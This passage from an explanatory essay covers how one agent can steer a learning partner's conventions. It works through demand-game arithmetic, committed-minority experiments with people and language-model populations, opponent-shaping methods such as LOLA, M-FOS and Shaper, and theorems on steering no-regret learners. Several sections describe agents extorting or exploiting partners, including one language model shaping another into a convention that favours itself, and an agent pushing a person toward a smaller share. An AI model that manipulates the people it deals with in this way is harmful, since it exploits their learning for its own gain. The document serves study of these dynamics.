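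The learner concedes when 4 is more than 5 × (1 − q), which happens once q passes one fifth. After the agent has claimed 6 for 25 rounds, the record holds 25 such claims out of 125, exactly a fifth, so one more is enough. Neither side earns anything during these 25 or so rounds, and the agent forgoes 125. It then gets 6 per round instead of 5, so it needs another 125 rounds to recover its loss. The learner also loses 125 in the deadlock, but it never recovers that loss because it now earns 4 per round instead of 5.

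The agent can't do this while giving up fewer points. At the start, the learner's total for always claiming 5 is 100 points ahead of its total for always claiming 4. Each time the agent claims 6, the gap shrinks by 4. Each time it claims 4 or 5, the gap grows by 1, so mixing in these lower claims doesn't reduce the points it gives up.

An agent loses far less, though, by influencing a convention while it is forming than by overturning it later. Every four rounds of 5–5 add one round to the later deadlock, so an agent that claimed 6 after only eight rounds of equal sharing would need about two rounds of deadlock.

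A greedier demand costs more. With claims of 2, 5 and 8, a learner who gives way gets only 2, so it holds out until the agent has claimed 8 in more than three-fifths of the rounds on record:

| | Claims of 4, 5, 6 | Claims of 2, 5, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high claims at which the learner concedes | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Rounds of deadlock | about 25 | about 150 |
| Amount the agent forgoes | 125 | 750 |
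| Agent's gain per round afterwards | 1 | 3 |
| Further rounds needed to recover the loss | 125 | 250 |

In general, if n rounds of 5–5 have gone by and the agent wants to leave the learner c per round, where c is less than 5, the deadlock lasts about n(5 − c)/c rounds. The agent then needs another 5n/c rounds to recover its loss. Of the two demands in the table, the greedier one would earn the agent more if the relationship had at least another 525 rounds to run. In a shorter relationship, the milder demand would be the better choice, because the learner would hold out longer against the greedier one.

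The agent also has to be patient. Let δ be its discount factor, which means that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to it as the same payoff now. Keeping to the equal split is worth 5/(1 − δ) to the agent. Steering brings nothing for 25 rounds and 6 per round from then on, which is worth 6 × δ²⁵/(1 − δ). So steering pays if

δ²⁵ > 5/6

A discount factor of 0.995 is high enough, because 0.995²⁵ is about 0.88, but 0.99 is too low, because 0.99²⁵ is about 0.78. The discount factor δ can also represent the chance that the relationship lasts for at least one more round, rather than impatience. In that case, 0.99 corresponds to an average of 100 rounds and 0.995 to 200. For claims of 2, 5 and 8, the condition is δ¹⁵⁰ > 5/8, so even 0.995 is too low and the agent needs about 0.997.

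### Memory as a defence

The agent's loss from steering grows in proportion to the length of the learner's memory. If the record held 1,000 rounds of 5–5, the deadlock would last about 250 rounds and the agent would lose 1,250 in payoff, which it would still recover in a long enough relationship. Unlike the fast side in the Red King models, this agent is prepared to wait, so learning slowly protects the learner only if the agent runs out of time or gives up.

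A learner with a limited memory is easier to steer, however long the old convention has lasted. If it remembers only the last 100 rounds, old claims of 5 drop out as new claims of 6 come in, and the agent can steer it in 21 rounds. If it remembers only the last 12, the agent needs just three. The agent forgoes 15 during those three rounds and recovers that within another 15 rounds.

Short memories can also make it harder to reach a convention at all. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) studies games in which both players get nothing unless they coordinate. Players who follow fictitious play may fail to coordinate with each other if their memory is limited, but almost surely succeed if they remember everything.

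### One person, many partners

So far the learner has had a single partner. In an anonymous online market, for instance, a person who deals with many partners may be unable to tell them apart, and she then has only one record for all of them. If she meets each partner equally often, the share of 6s in her record approaches the share of partners who claim 6. By the same calculation as before, she eventually concedes to everyone if more than a fifth of her partners claim 6 and the rest claim 5.

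An agent that accounts for a tenth of her encounters could therefore claim 6 for ever without changing her behaviour. Several agents could change it together, but slowly if there are only just enough of them. Suppose that a quarter of her partners claim 6 and that her record starts with 100 claims of 5. The share of 6s reaches a fifth only after another 400 encounters. About 100 of these end with nothing for either side, so the agents together forgo 500, four times as much as a single agent would if it were her only partner. Each agent would rather leave this loss to the others. Copies of the same program might avoid the problem, since they would all make the same claim without having to agree.

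This assumes that people bargain only with the other side of a market, as buyers do with sellers. If everyone bargains with everyone, the agents' gains may not last. Once most people have conceded and claim 4, claiming 6 earns a person more than 4 on average as long as fewer than a third of all claims are 6. So some people will start to claim 6, until about a third of all claims are 6. The agents' claims then succeed only two times in three and earn them 4 on average, less than they earned under the equal split. A larger group of agents does no better, because its members clash more often. To profit, the agents would have to avoid or recognise one another.

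Someone who can tell partners apart may keep separate conventions, which protects the convention among people better than it protects her when she deals with an agent. She can share equally with other people and claim 4 when she deals with an agent that always claims 6. The agents' habits then don't affect how people treat each other, and no agent needs a fifth of the population on its side. But she also starts with no record of each agent's behaviour. Unless she brings expectations from her other dealings, the agent has no long history of equal sharing to overcome, so its first few claims strongly influence what she expects from it.

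People also learn from partners who are themselves learning, so a change that starts with one player can spread. In *Learning from Personal Experience*, Ellison (1997) adds one rational player to a large population whose members each learn from their own encounters through a version of fictitious play. Behaviour spreads by contagion, and the rational player sometimes has an incentive to look beyond its immediate payoff. Schipper mentions Ellison's model as a case where strategic teaching can help a population reach an equilibrium.

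In games with two actions, Ellison found that the process favours the risk-dominant convention. In a simple matching game, this is the convention people would choose if they expected half of their partners to follow each one. For example, suppose two people earn 3 each if both use a new technical standard, 2 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. Anyone who expects more than two-fifths of partners to use the new standard should use it too, so the new standard is risk-dominant. A lone player may therefore have a lot of influence when steering people toward the risk-dominant convention, but much less when steering them away from it.

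### Committed minorities among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small group can overturn a convention among real people. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not. Players saw their partner's answer but could not tell who the partner was, so each player could keep only a single record for all their partners.

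Every group soon settled on one name. From then on, the experimenters' confederates always entered a different name, whatever their partners did. Confederates made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

The minorities of 21% or less all failed. On average, only 6% of the other players in their groups were using the new name in the final round. In all five groups with larger minorities, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

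This threshold is close to the one-fifth in the demand game, but it has a different cause. In the naming game, a player who goes only by how often she meets each name should keep to the old name until more than half of her partners use the new one. Centola and colleagues explain the lower threshold with a model in which each player uses the name she has met most often in her last M encounters. With M = 12 and a minority of 25%, a player will meet the new name three times on average, but by chance some players meet it seven times or more. They switch, and everyone who meets them is then more likely to switch too. If the minority is too small, the few converts go back to the old name before they have persuaded enough others, as also happened in the experiment.

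Memories of 9 to 13 encounters fitted the data well, and the model correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. According to Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, the model's threshold is about 24.2% for a memory of 12 encounters and about 40% for a memory of 100, because a run of chance meetings has less effect on a longer record. So a long memory can resist change better here than it does against a single patient agent. If the minority is a fixed share of the population, a longer memory can prevent the change for any practical length of time.

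The threshold also depends on what the two conventions are worth. In the model, a minority of less than 10% is enough if the new convention is worth twice as much as the old one. If the old convention is worth twice as much, a minority can still succeed, but it has to be larger. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect the 25% figure to be universal.

The experiment shows that determined players can lead real people to a convention chosen in advance. They did it by never changing their answer, without any model of how their partners learned. But the two names were equally good for everyone, and the other players lost money only while the group was divided. If an agent asks people to accept 4 where they used to get 5, they have a lasting reason to resist, so the 25% figure cannot be carried over to them.

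### Committed minorities among language models

AI agents that deal with each other can form conventions too, and other agents can overturn them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar naming game with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In most of the experiments in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and each chose a letter from a list. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's instructions included the results of its last five encounters but not the fact that it belonged to a larger group.

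Populations of all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached a shared convention, three of them within 15 rounds. The populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even when a copy of the model with no memory had no detectable preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the models responded to their first few results. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, a copy nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had just failed. But after failing with both letters, copies favoured M. A copy that had played M and then Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q in only 45%. This difference grew as the copies kept meeting, until the whole population used M.

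Ashery and colleagues then started populations with one of the two letters as the convention and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% for one model to 67% for another. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48, whose members remembered only three encounters. Overturning the letter that a model's populations tended to favour took a larger group than overturning the other.

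These thresholds apply to particular letters, instructions and models from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how newer systems would behave. Ashery and colleagues also left mixed groups of people and language models to future work. But the range of thresholds suggests that one can tell little about a minority's power from its size without also knowing how the others learn and which way they already lean. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 populations that started on the less favoured letter switched to the other one without any committed agents.

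## How do opponent-shaping algorithms steer a learning partner?

Machine-learning researchers have also built agents that use knowledge of how their partner learns, which an agent that commits to one claim and waits does not need. The technique, called opponent shaping, trains an agent to take account of how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. The "opponent" is the other player, even in games where the two sides have interests in common.

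In most of this research, the partner is a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings and keeps adjusting its own behaviour to raise its payoff. The partners in all of the experiments below are algorithms, not people.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method known as LOLA. A demand game with only two claims, 4 and 6, is enough to show how it works. Let p be the probability that the agent claims 6, and q the probability that the learner does. If both claim 6, they get nothing, so their expected payoffs are

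agent: V₁ = 4 + 2p − 6pq

learner: V₂ = 4 + 2q − 6pq

A naive learner changes q in proportion to the slope of its own payoff, ∂V₂/∂q, which is how fast V₂ rises as q rises:

Δq = η × ∂V₂/∂q = η(2 − 6p)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The learner becomes more demanding if the agent claims 6 less than a third of the time, and less demanding if the agent claims it more often.

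A naive agent would change p in the same way. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise the payoff it will have after the learner's next step, V₁(p, q + Δq). For a small step, this is roughly

V₁(p, q + Δq) ≈ V₁(p, q) + Δq × ∂V₁/∂q

The learner's step Δq depends on p, so the agent can influence it. Foerster and colleagues take this into account when they work out which way the agent should move. With δ as the agent's own learning rate, the update is

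Δp = δ × [∂V₁/∂p + η × ∂V₁/∂q × ∂²V₂/∂p∂q]

The first term in the brackets is the naive update. The rest is the shaping term, which multiplies how much the agent cares about the learner's behaviour by how much the agent can change the learner's next step. In this game, the learner's claims of 6 hurt the agent (∂V₁/∂q = −6p), and a more demanding agent makes the learner less demanding (∂²V₂/∂p∂q = −6). The two minus signs cancel:

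Δp = δ × [(2 − 6q) + 36ηp]

The shaping term therefore always pushes the agent towards claiming 6. Suppose both players start by claiming 6 half the time, and both learning rates are 0.1. A naive agent would back down, because the slope of its payoff is −1. For the LOLA agent, the shaping term adds 1.8, so it becomes more demanding instead:

| After update | Agent's chance of claiming 6 | Learner's chance of claiming 6 |
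|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After three updates, the players reach the convention that favours the agent. This is a small example of strategic teaching, because the agent's first step lowers its payoff against the learner's current behaviour.

In larger games, p and q become long lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, but the formula has the same form. To concentrate on shaping, Foerster and colleagues dropped a term that lets the agent adjust to where the learner is about to be, apart from any influence the agent has on the learner's step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) puts it back because its method needs both this term and the shaping term to make learning stable.

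### Where one step is not enough

The shaping term can reverse the effect of learning speed. Suppose the agent's learning rate is 0.2, twice the learner's. A naive agent would back down first and end up claiming 4, consistent with the slow-partner advantage. A LOLA agent with the same learning rate reaches a steady claim of 6 after two updates instead of three.

However, the shaping term is proportional to η, so it shrinks as the learner gets slower. If the agent's rate is 0.1 and the learner's is 0.02, the term adds only 0.36 at the start, too little to offset the slope of −1. The agent backs down and the learner ends up with 6. A learner this slow would eventually give way if the agent held out, but LOLA predicts only one learning step ahead, and the learner barely changes in one step.

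LOLA also has to know the learner's rule to predict its next step, and the basic versions read the learner's exact parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the parameters from the learner's moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins of two colours on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Pairs of naive learners took coins of either colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, while pairs that had to estimate the parameters did so only about 60% of the time. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* gives one reason why estimates cause trouble. Two neural networks can behave identically but have different parameters, and LOLA may then calculate a different update for each.

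### The partner's learning as one long game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, did away with the need for a formula for the partner's learning. Their method, M-FOS, treats everything the partner learns, from start to finish, as a single long game:

1. The partner starts with a random policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.
2. The two players play an episode of the underlying game.
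3. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses the policy it will use in the next episode.
4. They repeat this, 100 times in the simple games, and M-FOS adds up its payoffs from all the episodes.
5. A standard training algorithm adjusts how M-FOS chooses its policies so as to increase this total, and the process begins again with a new partner.

M-FOS can learn by trial and error that giving up reward in one episode leads to more reward many episodes later, without modelling why the partner responds as it does. In the simple games it still had access to the partner's current policy, but in the Coin Game it observed only the effects of the partner's past actions.

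Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS with LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.30 and M-FOS averaged −0.51. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, until the partner became fairly cooperative. It then alternated between a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep it going and one that mostly defected. The partner never adapted to the switching and averaged −2.14, less than it would have earned by always defecting.

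M-FOS uses one part to choose policies and another to play the game. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, combined them into one neural network, called Shaper, whose memory lasts for the partner's whole learning run. They compared it with M-FOS and with The Good Shepherd, an earlier algorithm that plays one unchanging policy throughout the run and can react only to the last round. One of their games was matching pennies, where one player wins 1 from the other if their two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The shaping agent's payoff per round stands first:

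| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| The Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |

The Good Shepherd shows how much an agent can gain by committing to one policy, though its training may have missed a better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to one policy was enough to get both players out of mutual defection. In matching pennies it gained the agent nothing, because the partner can learn a reply to any fixed policy, whereas Shaper won 0.9 per round by changing its play as the partner's habits changed.

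Shaper also earned more in the prisoner's dilemma than it could have through any commitment. A partner that best-responds averages at least −2, because it can get that much by always defecting. This limits the other player to an average of −0.5 at most, but Shaper averaged −0.1. An agent can therefore get more by shaping a learner than by committing openly, in practice as well as in theory, at least with this kind of learner.

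But the naive learners in these experiments are weaker than the no-regret learners in the theorems. Shaper's partner averaged −2.8 per round but could have averaged at least −2 by always defecting, so its regret was at least 0.8 per round. An agent also could not keep winning 0.9 per round at matching pennies against a no-regret learner, because steering such a learner gains nothing extra in a constant-sum game.

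### Giving each action the right credit

Most learning algorithms update from a batch of many games that they play at the same time, which makes it hard for a shaping agent to tell which of its actions influenced the partner. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out how an agent should credit its actions in this case. A policy gradient is a common training method that makes an action more likely if good payoffs follow it. With a batch of B games, their rule credits each action with

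(1/B) × (the agent's payoff in the rest of this episode of this game) + (1/B) × (the agent's payoff in all later episodes of all B games)

Until the partner updates, an action affects only the game in which the agent took it. Afterwards, its influence on the partner carries over into every game in the batch. Suppose a batch has B = 100 games, and a greedy move gains the agent 1 point now but makes the partner slightly less generous, which later lowers the agent's score by 0.05 points in each game. The loss totals 5 points across the batch, so the move leaves the agent 4 points worse off. An agent that counted only the game in which it made the move would register a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.05, so it would learn to be greedy.

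Meulemans and colleagues found that M-FOS puts too much weight on the current episode and so loses the signal it needs for shaping. In their own method, the agent infers how the partner is changing from its memory of many episodes, without needing the partner's policy or learning rule.

### Which side is slow?

In M-FOS, Shaper and the method of Meulemans and colleagues, training updates the shaping agent only after a whole run, while the partner updates after every episode or batch of episodes. In Lu and colleagues' simple games, the partner updated 100 times for each run that M-FOS learned from. The shaping agent is therefore the slow side in the Red King models' sense of speed, however fast it chooses its moves.

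Some of the agent's behaviour still changes quickly. M-FOS picks a new policy for each episode, and Shaper's memory lets it respond to what the partner has just learned. The plan behind these choices stays the same during the run. Whereas a stubborn player like Ben commits to a claim, these agents commit to a way of responding as the partner learns. Khan and colleagues tested this by having the partner stop learning after two episodes. Shaper adapted to the partner's frozen policy, but The Good Shepherd, which had no memory of the earlier episodes, did not.

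LOLA doesn't fit this pattern, because a LOLA agent updates as often as its partner. Its only advantage over a naive learner is that it anticipates its partner's learning, though only one step ahead.

The agents with longer foresight needed a lot of practice. Their training repeatedly reset the partner to a new random policy so that the agents could try different plans on it. Khan and colleagues then tested the trained agents on partners that had not appeared in training. Nobody can reset a person this way, so an agent that deals with people would have to practise on simulated people or learn from many real ones.

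### Language models playing chicken

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether large language models can shape each other's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024.

One of their games was chicken, a version of Schelling's contest between two drivers:

| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
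|---|---|---|
| **Shaper swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Shaper goes straight** | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

Chicken has two conventions. In each, one driver goes straight while the other swerves. As in the demand game, each convention favours a different player.

The models read a description of the payoffs and what both players had done in the last round, then answered with a single letter. The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes so far. Training updated the naive learner's weights after every episode of 20 rounds, but updated the shaper's only after a trial of five episodes, and rewarded the shaper for its total payoff over the trial.

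When two naive learners trained together, every run ended in one of the two conventions. Each player's payoff averaged 2.00 over ten runs, so each got the convention that favoured it about half the time. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 2.98 and its partner averaged 1.01.

The shaper might have won only because it had more information. To check this, Garcia Segura and colleagues let one of two naive learners see a count of the outcomes in the current episode. It averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38, which looks like an advantage. But at the start of training, 40% of the rounds were already ones in which this player went straight and its partner swerved. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the letters that stood for the partner's actions, which changed the partner's initial habits. Now the partner went straight and the better-informed player swerved in 46% of the early rounds:

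| First player, against this second partner | First player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with extra information | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Shaper | 2.99 | 1.01 |

With the same partner, the naive learner got the worse convention in every run, while the shaper consistently got the better one. For ordinary learners, then, the convention depended on where the two players started, and the shaper overcame a bad start. This is good evidence that one language model can lead another to a convention that favours the first model.

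This result doesn't show that shaping earns more than commitment, because the shaper's Stackelberg value of 3 is also the largest payoff in the table, as in the demand game. The shaper came within 0.02 of that value much as a committed player would, since early in training it sharply reduced how often it swerved. An agent with no model of learning could have done as well by always going straight, as long as its partner learned to swerve.

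The result held in most variations. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained shapers against partners that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shapers averaged between 2.95 and 3.00. When the instructions listed the actions in reverse order, both models initially swerved nearly every time, and the researchers had to add an incentive to explore. The shaper's average was then 2.77, because in one of the five runs both players kept swerving.

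In two other games, the shaper did earn more than it could have by commitment. One was a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 4, and the cooperator got 0. A partner that best-responds would get at least 1 by defecting, which would leave the shaper at most 3.67. The shaper averaged 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The other game was matching pennies, where the shaper won 0.99 per round. It played heads and tails equally often, so the partner could have broken even by choosing heads every time. Like the naive learners that Shaper faced, these partners had high regret.

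Garcia Segura and colleagues measured payoffs after training, in games between each shaper and the partner it had trained with, so the results don't show how a shaper would do against a partner it hadn't trained with. The models also had no way to talk, so they could not threaten, promise or explain, as most language models could in a real negotiation.

### When the partner gains too

Shaping can also benefit the partner. In the stag hunt game, two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt a stag and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. When Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two naive learners, nine runs in ten ended with both players hunting hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted the stag and averaged 3.96.

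Hunting the stag together was the best outcome for both players, so the shaper had no reason to do anything else. Garcia Segura and colleagues made the same point with a modified prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. This made cooperating with the partner better for the shaper than exploiting it. The shaper averaged 5.88 and its partner 2.86, compared with 1 each for two naive learners. The same kind of training therefore produced exploitation or cooperation depending on which outcome gave the shaper the highest payoff. In chicken, that outcome is the convention that is worse for its partner.

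The partner's payoff also depends on how well the shaper exploits it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that a naive learner did better against a LOLA agent (−1.54) than against another naive learner (−1.99), although the LOLA agent did better still (−1.28). Against M-FOS, which looks much further ahead, the naive learner did worse than it did against another naive learner.

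In a more complex setting, the shaper's partner gained nearly as much as the shaper. Khan and colleagues turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game on a grid in which players first collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. The mix of coins a player holds determines how likely it is to cooperate when the two meet. In the early episodes, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. Its partner was left with "cooperate" coins, got some reward for using them, and learned to prefer them. Shaper ended up scoring 22.44 points per episode and its partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners.

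However, a high score does not always mean that an agent has steered its partner. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that trained agents could reach every coin before an inexperienced partner did, which left the partner no chance to learn. For the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, they therefore checked that partners could still collect coins and learn against experienced players.

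### When both sides shape

LOLA agents can do badly against each other because each assumes that the other is a naive learner. In the demand game with claims of 4 and 6, two LOLA agents that start at one half both become more demanding because each expects the other to back down. With learning rates of 0.1, they end up claiming 6 with probability 5/6 and earn 1.5 each on average. Two naive learners from the same start would end up claiming 6 with probability 1/3 and earn 4 each.

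*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant": LOLA agents expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. Lu and colleagues measured what it can cost in a version of chicken where a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 at the other's expense, and both get 0 if they both swerve:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a copy of itself |
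|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.01 each |
| Chicken, LOLA | 0.94, −0.97 | −85.96 each |
| Chicken, M-FOS | 0.97, −1.03 | −0.01 each |

In chicken, LOLA and M-FOS agents both get nearly the full 1 point against a naive learner. But two LOLA agents playing each other crash most of the time, while two M-FOS agents almost never do. In the prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of agent cooperate with copies of themselves.

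M-FOS avoids the crashes because it learned in training what happens when the other agent shapes too. Lu and colleagues first paired it only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The average of −0.01 means that neither agent regularly beat the other, but they could have either both swerved or each won about half the time.

When M-FOS played chicken against LOLA, the result depended on who became aggressive first. LOLA usually goes straight after a single update. M-FOS normally had to start with a random policy, so it met a LOLA agent that was already going straight and lost by −0.94 to 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening policy as well, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. In this version of chicken, the two payoffs add up to zero unless the players crash, so a combined loss of 1 means they still crashed about once in 200 rounds.

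*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Meulemans and colleagues to explain why shaping tends to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that meets a naive learner does best to extort it, which means rewarding the learner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

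Weis and colleagues showed that agents can learn to shape a partner without an algorithm designed for shaping. LOLA and later methods such as Advantage Alignment calculate how to influence a partner from an explicit model of its next update. M-FOS and Shaper don't need such a model, but they need a partner that updates more often than they do. Weis and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agents were sequence models, which choose each move based on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Each agent played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a simple random strategy that never changed. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

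The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. If Weis and colleagues told them who their partner was, or trained them only against each other, they ended up defecting. To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

- They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to recognise a strategy and switch to the best response within a single episode, without any change to its weights.
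- They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of how readily it adapted.
- They then trained two of these extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then, as training changed their weights, from one episode to the next.

Each learning agent therefore adapts quickly during an episode, which the extorting agent exploited, and slowly over many episodes as its weights change, which is how it learns to extort others. The frozen agent was like the fast species in the Red King models, because it kept giving the best response to a partner whose underlying policy changed far more slowly. Language models also adapt within a conversation, and Weis and colleagues suggest that similar training could lead them to cooperate, but do not test whether such models would be equally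 easy to extort.

Their experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents both gain if they stop defecting. In the demand game with claims of 4, 5 and 6, players who have reached a convention can't both gain by switching to another, because every convention divides the same 10 points. Two shapers trying to steer each other in this game could settle on 5–5, but they could also both keep claiming 6 and get nothing, much as the LOLA agents did in chicken.

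## What must a steering agent know, and can it work out what to do?

In the theorems described so far, the steering agent knows the learner's payoffs, and in the shaping experiments it could practise on a series of new partners. An agent that deals with a person may have neither advantage, in which case it has to find out what the person wants and then work out a plan.

### Two learners who look the same

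In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that no method lets an agent that knows only its own payoffs learn during the game how to earn its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. This holds even if the agent also knows that the learner's payoffs come from one of two tables.

In their example, the agent chooses Up or Down and the learner chooses Left or Right. The learner may be "fixed" or "flexible". The agent's payoff stands first, and 0.1 takes the place of a small number in the original:

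| | Fixed: Left | Fixed: Right | Flexible: Left | Flexible: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

A fixed learner prefers Right whatever the agent does, so the agent's best option is to play Down and earn 0.1 per round. A flexible learner prefers Left against Up and Right against Down. If the agent commits to playing Up slightly more than half the time, a flexible learner plays Left and the agent earns almost 0.5 per round.

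But a flexible learner can look like a fixed one by always playing Right. If the agent responds with Down, Right is the flexible learner's best response too, so it has no regret. It earns 1 per round, twice what it would earn under the commitment the agent prefers.

The agent could test the learner by playing Up. Each test lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 if the learner is fixed, so the agent can test in only a shrinking share of the rounds if it is to earn its Stackelberg value from a fixed learner. A flexible learner can keep playing Right through that many tests without regret, because Right is still its best single action over the whole game as long as the agent mostly plays Down. If the agent plays Up much more often than that, the learner switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm, which protects it against any agent.

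The learner in this proof sets its patience according to the agent's method, so the theorem doesn't show that one learner can defeat every agent. An agent that knew which table it faced could steer either learner, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is learning the payoffs, not steering itself.

The demand game has a similar problem. Suppose again that an agent and a learner have shared equally for 100 rounds, and the agent then starts to claim 6. A learner with no alternative gives way after about 25 rounds. A learner who could earn 4.5 per round elsewhere leaves after 12, because it then expects less than 4.5 from claiming 5. The two learners behave identically until the second one leaves, so the agent cannot tell from their behaviour that it is about to lose a partner who was worth 5 per round.

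### Exploring, then committing

An agent needs to know how the learner would best-respond to each strategy the agent might use, but not the learner's exact payoffs. Doubling all the learner's payoffs wouldn't change those responses, and neither would adding a bonus that depends only on what the agent does. With a person, for example, the agent needs to know when they would prefer one action to another, but not how much $10 matters to them.

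Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that the agent explore first and then commit to a single strategy. If exploration takes a vanishing share of the game and gives a good enough estimate, the agent's average payoff approaches its Stackelberg value.

The agent has to commit cautiously. Even if it knows the learner's payoffs, it may have to shift its strategy slightly to break a tie between the learner's best responses, and if it can only estimate those payoffs, it needs a wider margin. The margin slightly reduces the agent's own payoff in every round. But if it is too narrow, the learner loses very little by making a mistake, so a no-regret learner can make many of them.

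Zhang and colleagues calculated how well an agent can balance these two losses. If the learner's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, T, the agent's total shortfall grows as T^(3/4), which they show is essentially the best possible rate. At that rate, the game must be 16 times as long to halve the average shortfall per round.

Whether the agent can get a good estimate depends on how the learner adapts. Zhang and colleagues give methods for two cases:

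- Some learners always shift towards a better response to the agent's last move. If such a learner has two actions, the direction of the shift shows which of them is better. The agent can try an even mixture of its own two actions, then a quarter or three-quarters depending on the result, and so on. Ten trials locate the point where the learner changes its mind to within about 0.001.
- Other learners follow mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. If the agent knows the learner's step size and the exact form of its rule, the size of each shift shows how much better one action did than another. The agent plays each of its own actions in turn and repeats them to average out noise, which the learner may have added on purpose to hide its payoffs.

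In both cases the agent sees the learner's probabilities, but with a person it would see only their choices. An agent would need to see about 2,500 choices to tell a 52% chance of conceding from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence, and the person would keep learning in the meantime.

### Probing a learner who is slow to forget

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* compares how quickly an agent can probe different kinds of learner. The agent plays one strategy until that strategy makes up most of the history the learner uses, then observes the learner's response.

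This works quickly against a learner with no adaptive regret, meaning one whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game, not just over the whole game. Such a learner has to respond soon after the agent changes its behaviour, so the number of rounds the agent needs grows at most polynomially with the number of probes. Against no-regret learners in general, the paper's method can take exponentially many rounds.

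The difficulty comes from learners who average over their entire past. Suppose such a learner reveals its best response to an action only once that action makes up two-thirds of the record. Each new probe must then last twice as long as everything before it, so the record triples with each probe. If the first probe takes 10 rounds, ten probes take almost 200,000 rounds and twenty take more than 11 billion.

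No method avoids this in every game. The paper constructs games in which the learner has "safety" actions that hedge between several of the agent's actions and pay the agent nothing. Against one particular mean-based learner, the agent needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of its own actions to get close to its Stackelberg value. Against any no-swap-regret learner, a polynomial number is enough in the same games. So an agent can sometimes learn to steer a no-swap-regret learner in fewer rounds, even though that learner never lets it earn more than its Stackelberg value.

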